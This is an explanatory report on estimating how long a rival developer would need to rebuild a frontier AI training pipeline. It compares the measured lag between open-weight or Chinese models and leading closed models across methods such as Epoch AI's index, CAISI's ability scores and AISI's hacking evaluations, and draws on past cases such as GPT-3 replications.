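# Estimating how long a rival would need to rebuild a frontier AI model pipeline

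## The parts of a frontier model pipeline and the question to settle first

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A pipeline is the computing power, training software, data, human feedback, tests and staff that let a developer train one such model and then a better one. Rebuild time is the time between an organisation's decision to build its own pipeline and its first model that meets a stated standard. The leader is the developer whose model or pipeline sets the target, and the rival is the developer trying to match it.

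Governments need these estimates when they decide whether to restrict exports of AI chips. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 few people doubted that China was catching up, and the main dispute in AI security was how quickly. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, credits export controls with helping to protect a large American lead in computing power, but concedes that Chinese developers are "not far behind" on the models themselves.

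Developers also have to decide what to publish and what to protect. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' case studies of models like GPT-3, estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine, apparently in part to delay wide access to such models. People who plan safety work also need to know how much time a lead gives them. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ties one plan to a lead of one to three years and another to a lead of two to nine months, so a planner who misjudges the lead by a year may prepare for the wrong one. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists a large lead among the reasons a developer might slow down in a different way.

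### From chips to a tested model

The most capable developers publish little about how they work. Two developers just behind them have published fuller accounts. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that Microsoft trained from scratch, and the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

The first part of the pipeline is computing power, meaning thousands of specialised chips wired together to work on one model. Microsoft AI pretrained its model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at a single site. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that AI developers spend most of their computing budget on experiments, so a rival needs more chips than the final training run alone requires.

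Training software splits the model across those chips, synchronizes them, saves progress and restarts the job when hardware fails. Microsoft AI wrote one framework for training and another for reinforcement learning, because the available open-source tools could not handle reinforcement learning at the scale it wanted. Every training stage and the small experiments before the big runs use this software.

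Pretraining data is the text the model first learns from, including web pages, code, books and academic papers. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Staff extract the text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each source to use. Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models to help it choose the mixture, so the data team needed chips and working software before it could finish its job. Developers disagree about whether to use AI-written text. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens and tried to exclude anything an AI had written, whereas the K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens with other models.

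Pretraining uses the chips to train a model on that data to predict the next token, which gives the model most of its knowledge. Both teams followed this with mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text and longer documents. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but "can do almost nothing with it on command", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning.

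Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant or agent. It relies partly on supervised examples, which are worked answers that teach the model what a good response looks like. These may come from people or another model.

Developers use human feedback to train for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request. The developer trains a reward model to predict their judgements, then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Microsoft AI bought its comparisons from annotators at several vendors and made its reward model by further training a version of its own base model, so it could not build the reward model until pretraining had produced that base model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers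 keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models in production.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs no human judge for each attempt. The model practises in a reinforcement-learning environment, which combines a task, a simulated setting and an automatic check of success. For a programming task, Microsoft AI packages a copy of a real code repository with a description of the problem and a set of tests. The model edits the code, a program runs the tests, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes, as *What Broke & Why* explains, and cannot reward an attempt the model never makes. This matters for any timetable because a rival with a weak base model can't repair it by buying more environments.

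Developers test the model throughout this process. They score partly trained versions, write private tests that cannot have leaked into the training data, and pay people to try to provoke unsafe behaviour. They use the results to adjust the data and training. For example, the K2 Team found that its nearly finished flagship model struggled with unfamiliar formats for agent work, so it added a final round of supervised examples to fix this.

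*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the 2022 post-training recipe as a single sequence from supervised examples to a reward model to reinforcement learning. By 2026 many developers were training several specialist models and combining them. Microsoft AI trained three specialists, covering science and mathematics, agentic coding, and helpfulness and safety, then used their answers as supervised examples for one combined model. The K2 Team trained five and merged their parameters directly. This change helps a rival rebuilding the pipeline, because separate teams can work on the specialists at the same time once they share a base model.

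Adding up published training times gives the time to run a pipeline that already works, which is a small part of the time to build one. These training times are short compared with the years that people often imagine. In notes on the Microsoft run, Lockwood puts pretraining at 459 hours. With the 51 hours of overhead that Microsoft AI reported, the run took about three weeks, but Microsoft AI had gone through five major generations of its design by the time of that final run. Post-training of the K2 flagship took 13.3 days, excluding the gaps for preparing data, running experiments and waiting for machines.

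### Lag is not rebuild time

Officials and journalists usually quote a lag: the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the rival reaching the same level. It is tempting to read a lag of, say, six months as the time that a newcomer would need. A line of arithmetic shows why this is wrong. Let *d* be the number of months from the leader reaching the level to the rival's decision to build a pipeline, and let *R* be the rival's rebuild time. Then

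lag = *d* + *R*

For an established rival, *d* is negative because the rival started building long before the leader reached the level in question. Suppose a company began its pipeline 36 months before the leader reached some level and matched that level 6 months after the leader did. Its lag is 6 months and its rebuild time is 42 months. A newcomer that started on the day the leader reached the level and also took 42 months would have a lag of 42 months.

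A rival's lag can also be longer than its rebuild time. A company that starts five years late, when chips are cheaper and the methods are in textbooks, might need only 18 months to rebuild the pipeline, but its lag would be 78 months. So neither number sets a limit on the other. An established rival's lag can even be shorter than the time needed to train a single model, since it may have started training before the leader announced anything.

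### Four things people mean by "rebuild"

Replicating a known model is the narrowest task. Rethink Priorities defines replication as training a model with an identical architecture from random starting values and scoring within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. This requires knowing the architecture, which developers of closed models now seldom disclose.

The estimate can be very different if the rival only has to match the model's performance and doesn't have to copy the model. After OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind had a better model in seven months, while the first successful explicit replication, by Meta AI, took 23. DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, so the difference reflects the organisations as well as the tasks. Both figures also count from GPT-3's publication, not from when either company decided to start, so they measure lag rather than time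 spent building.

Building a pipeline that can keep producing models is a larger undertaking. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes the company's aim as "a repeatable system" that can absorb better data, rewards and computing power. The distinction matters most when a rival uses distillation, which means training its model on another model's outputs. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that answers from a stronger model speed up the start of post-training. Microsoft AI argues that the imitator then remains tied to the stronger model's design choices. Microsoft AI has a commercial reason to say so, since it advertises its model as free of distillation. But Epoch AI, an outside observer, holds a compatible view that a follower wanting broad reasoning ability will probably still have to build its own environments and do its own reinforcement learning. A rival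 can therefore match a model's score once without having most of the pipeline needed to keep producing models.

Catching a leader that keeps improving is harder still. Epoch AI argues that a follower with less computing power can out-innovate the leader, replicate its innovations, or train on its models' outputs, but that only out-innovating offers a chance of overtaking. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. However good its pipeline, a rival closes the gap only if it improves faster than the leader. If it is 24 months of the leader's progress behind and improves one and a half times as fast, it closes half a month of the gap each month and catches up after 48 months.

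### Six points that fix the question

Nobody can estimate how long a rebuild would take until the person asking specifies who the rival is, what it already owns, what the target is, what counts as matching the target, what the rival may copy or buy, and how certain the estimate must be.

The rival's identity and starting assets matter because money and skill can partly replace each other. Rethink Priorities estimated that an organisation trying to rebuild GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing would have needed talent and hardware found only at the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failures, and roughly four people with two years of relevant experience would have been enough. Those sums are far out of date, but money can still make up for some lack of skill. Some assets are hard to buy at any price. Microsoft AI, for instance, trained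 its model's style partly on filtered logs from its Copilot assistant, and a newcomer has no users to generate such logs.

Choosing which model to use as the target is difficult because several well-known models can come from one pretraining run. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for its reasoning models o1 and o3 and for the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, also found that improvements increasingly come from post-training. A rival that already has a good base model therefore faces a much shorter job than one that has none, even if both want to rebuild the same model.

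Whether a rival has matched a model can depend on the test used. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, Microsoft AI's model scored 52.8% against 53.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which most people would call a match. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models work through a command line, it scored 46.0% against 65.4%. In blind comparisons, human raters preferred Opus 52% of the time and the Microsoft model 43%. It is safer to use a broad measure along with a blind comparison by people. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

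How much work a rival has left depends on what it is allowed to copy or buy. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories along with its models, and a rival that is allowed to use them can skip part of the work on data and software. Microsoft AI did not publish its full list of datasets and data suppliers, partly for competitive reasons.

The estimate should be a range, because different decisions require different levels of certainty. Rethink Priorities guessed that if OpenAI had not published its key papers, someone else would have made the same discovery in six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. An official worried about the earliest plausible date should use a figure near one month, while someone who must be nearly certain that a rival has caught up should use one near 18.

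The table applies the six points to an invented case, a rich company that has chips but no language-model team.

| Point to fix | Vague question: "How long would a rich company need to build a frontier model?" | Precise version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival | "A rich company" | A profitable technology company that can fund the whole project and faces no export restrictions |
| What it owns | Not stated | 50,000 working chips of the GB200 class in one data centre, with the engineers who run them; nobody who has trained a large language model, and no training software, text corpus or human-preference data |
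| The target | "A frontier model" | A pipeline that can reach the level of the best publicly available model of 1 December 2026; the target does not move |
| The test | Not stated | A model trained from scratch scores at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and raters in a blind comparison choose it at least as often as the target |
| What it may copy or buy | Not stated | Allowed: published papers, open code and datasets, experienced hires, data from vendors. Not allowed: another developer's parameters as a starting point, training on the leader's outputs, theft |
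| Certainty | "How long" | The number of months from the decision to start by which the chance of success is 50%, and the number by which it is 90% |

The chip count is about six times what Microsoft AI used for pretraining, which leaves room for a larger model and for experiments, so a hardware shortage should not be the main factor in the estimate. Training from scratch is an indirect check that the pipeline works. A stricter test would require a second, better model from the same team, but the result would take longer.

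## Measuring how far behind the rival is today

The rich company in the table above has no model yet, so it has no lag to measure. For established rivals, the lag is a good place to start because outsiders can measure it by testing finished models.

Few published measurements of the lag cover a single company. Most compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through a service the developer controls. Others compare Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 both comparisons usually involve the same models, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai make the strongest open-weight models and American companies make the strongest closed ones. The lag reported for open models is that of whichever rival is doing best at the time, so any particular rival may be further behind.

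### Comparing scores on one index

The simplest method scores every model on one scale and finds when the leader had the rival's current score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The time since that date was that day's lag, which averaged four months over the period. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average of three months.

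The measured lag depends on what "significantly" means. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch AI recomputes the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts the open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recomputations. This lenient test gives a lag of four months, which rises to six if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright.

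The measured lag also depends on which leading model's release the analyst counts from. On Epoch AI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 (7 August 2025) scores 150.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) scores 153.5, and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) scores 151.6. If we consider only these three models, Gemini 3 Pro was the first to exceed 151.6, and counting from its release gives a lag of five months. Counting from the release of GPT-5, which is about as good as Kimi K2.6, gives more than eight. Either rule is reasonable, but an analyst who switches between them will see changes in the lag that didn't happen.

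Epoch AI also estimates that the gap averaged 8 ECI points in early 2026 (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so converting the gap into time at OpenAI's pace gives about twice the lag that Epoch AI reports. The matching rule and the starting date partly explain the discrepancy.

Point gaps from different editions of the index are hard to compare because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 scored nearly six points below GPT-5's best score in the October 2025 edition, but less than three points below it in the May 2026 edition. An analyst tracking the gap in points over time should recompute the earlier gap from the latest scores.

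### Fitting ability and difficulty together

Any overall score needs a way to combine easy tests with hard ones. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows one from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students by the exam questions they answered correctly. CAISI (2026) used it to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in April 2026. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

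p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time.

CAISI runs the models on its benchmarks and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For the DeepSeek evaluation, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and weighted five domains equally: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plots ability against release date and fits a straight line through the models that set a new record for their country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese records.

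The formula also gives the scores a concrete meaning. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), which works out to e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI stretches the scale so that every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so the ratio of their odds is

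3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

Each score has a margin of error of about 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 10 and 16.

The factor of 12.5 applies to the odds of solving a task, not to the number of tasks solved. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 58% of the time. On easy tasks, the two models' success rates are almost equal.

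CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI read DeepSeek's own benchmark results as putting the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, that the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", a longer lag than its benchmark results suggest.

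CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The drop in the lag from eight months to six may reflect a change in the tests. The new set did not include abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done especially badly, scoring 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5.

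### Timing each threshold

Another method needs no common scale. The analyst marks off a series of scores on one benchmark, usually every five percentage points. For each mark, the analyst measures the time between the release of the first closed model to pass it and the release of the first open-weight model to pass it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If these were the first closed and open-weight models to pass a mark, the gap at that mark is 4.3 months. The analyst repeats this on other benchmarks and draws a smoothed curve through the gaps.

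Deciding which crossings to count is harder than the arithmetic. Testers seldom run every model, so the analyst has to discard a mark if some untested model would probably have passed it first. One large jump can carry a model past several marks, so each pair of models should count only once per benchmark. The first model past a mark is often one that scored above its true level by chance. Testers run more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky early crossing and probably lengthens the measured lag.

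In spring 2026, open-weight models were an estimated 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions outsiders cannot see, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. These estimates are based on about 110 crossings on 17 benchmarks.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the same idea to a composite score, the Intelligence Index of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model that outscored all earlier open-weight models, it measures the time since a closed model first scored at least as high. Only 23 of 324 open-weight models qualified. By June 2026 the lag was 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2. It had earlier been as short as 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and as long as 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

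### Looking backward and looking forward

All the figures so far look backward: they give the time since the leader was at the level the rival has reached today. People who plan around a lead usually want the forward-looking gap, which is how long the rival will need to reach the level the leader has today. If both sides improve at steady rates and the leader is *G* points ahead, then

backward-looking gap = *G* ÷ (leader's points per month)

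forward-looking gap = *G* ÷ (rival's points per month)

Suppose the leader is 12 points ahead and gains 2 points a month. The backward-looking gap is 6 months. If the rival gains 1.5 points a month, it will need 8 months to reach the leader's present level, and if it gains 3 a month it will need 4. This catch-up time equals the backward-looking gap only when both sides improve at the same rate. CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a backward-looking gap, so it doesn't predict that DeepSeek will match GPT-5.5 in eight months.

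Once a rival has matched a leader's model, the time it took gives both the forward-looking and the backward-looking gap, but for different dates. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 was the forward-looking gap in September 2024, though nobody could have known it then, and the backward-looking gap in January 2025.

This makes recent forward-looking gaps easy to underestimate. Suppose the leader passed ten marks six months ago, and the rival has since passed four of them, after 2, 3, 4 and 5 months. Those four gaps average 3.5 months. The other six are already at least 6 months long, so the average across all ten is at least 5 months, and that minimum will rise until the rival passes every mark. Leaving out the marks the rival hasn't passed makes it look faster than it is, especially in the most recent period, which is usually the one people care about.

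The analyst can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to date each gap by the rival's model instead of the leader's, which gives a backward-looking series that is comparable over time. The other is to keep the unfinished crossings and treat the time elapsed so far as a minimum for each, as medical statisticians do with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

### Why the answers differ

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. Together with the measurements above, its results show how much estimates of a single model's lag can differ.

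| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yaroslavvb: Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI: short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI: simulated network attack | More than about 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI: several skills combined | 8 months | 6 months |

Public tests can understate how far behind a rival is, because developers can prepare for them. Developers may fail to filter a test's questions out of the training data, or they may build practice tasks that closely resemble it. CAISI uses both public and private tests of software engineering. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude scored 60%.

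Private tests can instead make the lag look too long, because their questions are more likely to leak to closed developers. To test a closed model, testers usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers, but they can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Such leaks probably explain less of the difference between public and private results than training for public tests does, but they are a reason to treat 8 to 10 months as an estimate rather than the true lag.

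The choice of test subjects can affect the measured lag as much as secrecy does. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5's 96% on one of CAISI's three mathematics tests and beat Opus 4.6 on all three. An index with a lot of school-competition mathematics will therefore show a shorter lag than one with a lot of hacking. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is an extreme example. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index and first on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages.

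Developers' own scores are a poor basis for estimating a lag, even when they are honest, because the developer picks the tests and the settings. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI's choice of benchmarks is less open to this objection because it committed to the overall set for the DeepSeek evaluation before it saw the results.

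The way a tester runs an open-weight model can also make it score below its true ability. Testers who want to keep their questions private often rent the model from an outside hosting company, and a faulty or compressed installation can lower its scores without anyone noticing. CAISI avoids this by running the models on servers it controls and checking that it can reproduce some of the developer's published scores. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

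Finally, every one of these measurements relies on the models that the leader lets people test. Epoch AI points out that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, so its lag may be too short. The correction is simple when the dates are known:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay

where each delay is the time from the end of training to release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article, note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They put the delay for Anthropic's Mythos at 114 days, counting from an assumed end of training in mid-February 2026 to the release of Claude Fable. With a delay of 114 days for the leader and, say, one month for the rival, a lag of four months between releases becomes nearly seven between finished models. The rival's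 delay is a guess here, and outsiders rarely know either figure with confidence.

### Results by skill

An overall lag can hide large differences between skills. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93.1% on a mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored only 40.0%, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. In 2026, rivals still match the leader soonest on short problems with a definite answer, and take longer to catch up on tasks in which the model has to take many steps by itself.

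AISI's results fit this pattern. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because the model lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

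More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, was six to seven months behind closed models. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, which it tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Kimi K3 shows why a security official should look at the relevant skill rather than the general ranking. On 22 July 2026, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead "from months to weeks". The next day, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model performed well ahead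 of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target machine, whereas the strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes did not convert these results into months, and a conversion would be unreliable because their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. But the gap of 0 to 20 on the hardest outcome makes a lead of only a few weeks unlikely, at least in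 hacking.

### Is the gap closing?

Many headlines in 2026 gave China's lag in AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence tracks the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by China Daily, reports that it fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg's figure for May is more than three times Stanford's for March, so the two were probably measuring different things.

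A percentage gap can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. CAISI estimated that the odds of success for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by a factor of 12.5. With that difference, the stronger model is 43 percentage points ahead on tasks that the weaker one solves half the time. If both improve equally until the weaker one solves 90% of those tasks, the stronger one solves 99% and the gap is 9 points. The gap shrinks because the tasks have become easy for both models, so a smaller gap is evidence of catching up only if the tests stay hard.

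Leaderboards based on human votes avoid this ceiling. On LM Arena, people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one, so there is no maximum score. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the 50th fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. This is good evidence that more developers are now close to the front, but weaker evidence of how many months behind they are. Voters who compare single answers also may not notice differences in long, independent work.

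Cloutier and colleagues make the best case that rivals are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and directly measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. For reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, it took 8.5 months. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time halves with each era, partly because distillation helps rivals copy.

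Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. Six months is about 70% of eight and a half, and GPT-5.2 was the stronger of the two starting models on their tests. The result also depends on which benchmarks define an era. In the crossings described earlier, an open-weight model matched o1-preview on several tests in 4.3 months, about half the time they give. The time needed to match the first model of an era also doesn't measure how far the rival is behind the leader's newest model. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their composite.

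Other measurements suggest a wider gap. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, although the first figure covers nearly three years and the second only five months. Threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks show the shortest lag around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and a longer one since. yaroslavvb's series, which uses a single index, shows nearly the opposite, as the lag peaked in December 2024 and was shorter afterwards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI believes the gap between American and Chinese models keeps widening. CAISI makes a weaker claim in its written evaluation, that American models "tend" to lead by roughly eight months.

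These descriptions can both be true because a lead can grow in points while staying the same in months. If the rival stays eight months behind while the leader speeds up from 30 points a month to 60, the gap grows from 240 points to 480.

CAISI's method is open to several objections. It summarizes each model's ability as a single number, which fits poorly when a model is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at hacking. It also weights domains equally, which gives some tests a great deal of influence. In the DeepSeek evaluation, one benchmark supplied the whole abstract reasoning score and another the whole hacking score, so those two tests carried two fifths of the weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed badly on both, and CAISI had to estimate the hacking result from a subset of the tasks. Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI keeps it private. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI's scores tend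 to be lower than other testers' scores.

CAISI also has an institutional interest in the answer. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary responded to its first DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". The best evidence that this interest did not skew CAISI's results is that others have found similar ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, and AISI, which belongs to another government and used its own short tasks, reached the same conclusion. This agreement supports CAISI's testing of hacking, but it does not show how CAISI should weigh the other domains.

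The evidence of a shorter lag is also most consistent for hacking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those it tested in 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months used a different index, so it is not a sign that the lag has grown again. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

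Estimates made in 2026 put the lag in overall ability at about two to ten months. The estimates differ more between methods than any single method's results have changed during the year, so it remains uncertain whether the gap is widening or narrowing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Such a forecast is not evidence of a widening gap, because some methods already gave lags of that size in the spring.

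### Choosing and reporting a figure

1. Name both sides. "Open-weight against closed", "China against the United States" and "Moonshot AI against Anthropic" are different comparisons.
2. Choose tests that fit the decision. An official worried about cyberattacks should use a hacking lag, and a company choosing a general assistant should use a broad index.
3. Use scores from an independent tester, including at least one private test, and check that the tester could reproduce some of the developer's own results.
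4. State what counts as a match and when the clock starts. With Epoch AI's data, changing the matching rule alone moves the answer from four months to six.
5. Calculate the lag by at least two methods and report the range. An average of two months and eight months would hide the disagreement.
6. Say whether the figure looks backward or forward, and whether it covers only released models. If there is evidence about unreleased ones, give the corrected figure separately.
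7. To show a trend, use one method throughout and recompute the old values with the current version of the tests.

The statement "China is six months behind" meets almost none of these conditions. A better one would be: "On 16 October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, counting only released models."

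## How long past rebuilds took

A forecaster can estimate how long a pipeline takes to build by looking at organisations that have tried to build one. Forecasters call such comparable past cases a reference class. A reference class gives a first estimate that doesn't depend on a project plan, which is useful because plans for large technical projects tend to leave out things that will go wrong.

For each case, the forecaster should record when the developer started, what it already had, when it released a model, and how far behind the frontier that model was. A nine-month rebuild by a company with its own data centres is poor evidence of how long a start-up would need. The gap to the frontier matters because a developer can produce a mediocre model sooner than a competitive one.

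### The wait before the work

GPT-3 is old for this field, but the efforts to reproduce it are still among the best-documented cases. A core team of 25 people at OpenAI spent about 92 days on the model. Meta AI's deliberate copy, OPT-175B, took 11 people about 78 days, yet it appeared 23 months after GPT-3. In the equation lag = *d* + *R*, *R* was less than three months and *d* was about 20 months.

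A newcomer would have needed more than 78 days, because Meta AI already had chips and researchers. Meta AI also relied on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, two free software packages for splitting a large model across many chips. The paper that explained how to combine the main splitting techniques at that scale came out in April 2021, 11 months after GPT-3, so starting later probably shortened Meta AI's work.

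Rethink Priorities found that the cost of computing and a shortage of experienced people held back most organisations that might have copied GPT-3. DeepMind and Google were held back instead by a lack of conviction that a much larger language model would be so useful and that the gains from size would be so predictable. DeepMind was already coming round to this view when GPT-3 appeared, which helps explain why it surpassed GPT-3 with Gopher in only seven months. Google had paid less attention and took an estimated 18 months to do the same with PaLM.

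This explanation is less certain than the dates because outsiders can't check what managers at either laboratory believed. But DeepMind and Google had the same parent company, so a difference in resources would not easily explain the 11 months between them.

Waiting to rebuild GPT-3 made the work much cheaper but not much faster. Rethink Priorities estimates that compute for the whole GPT-3 project, including experiments and failed runs, cost about $49 million, compared with $6 million for OPT-175B. Newer chips account for most of the saving. The GPT-3 project took 92 days and the OPT-175B project took 78.

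By 2026, large technology companies no longer need persuading that language models matter, so a forecaster shouldn't add 20 months of hesitation to every estimate. The lesson from GPT-3 is to look for the date when the rival committed people and chips to the project. A rival that can build a pipeline but hasn't decided to may stay far behind for years and then catch up quickly.

### Adding one method to a working pipeline

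OpenAI's o1-preview was the first widely available reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 came out 4.3 months later. It scores 139.9 on ECI, above o1-preview (136.0) but below the full o1 (142.8), which OpenAI had released a month before R1. DeepSeek was therefore between one and four months behind, depending on which OpenAI model R1 is compared with.

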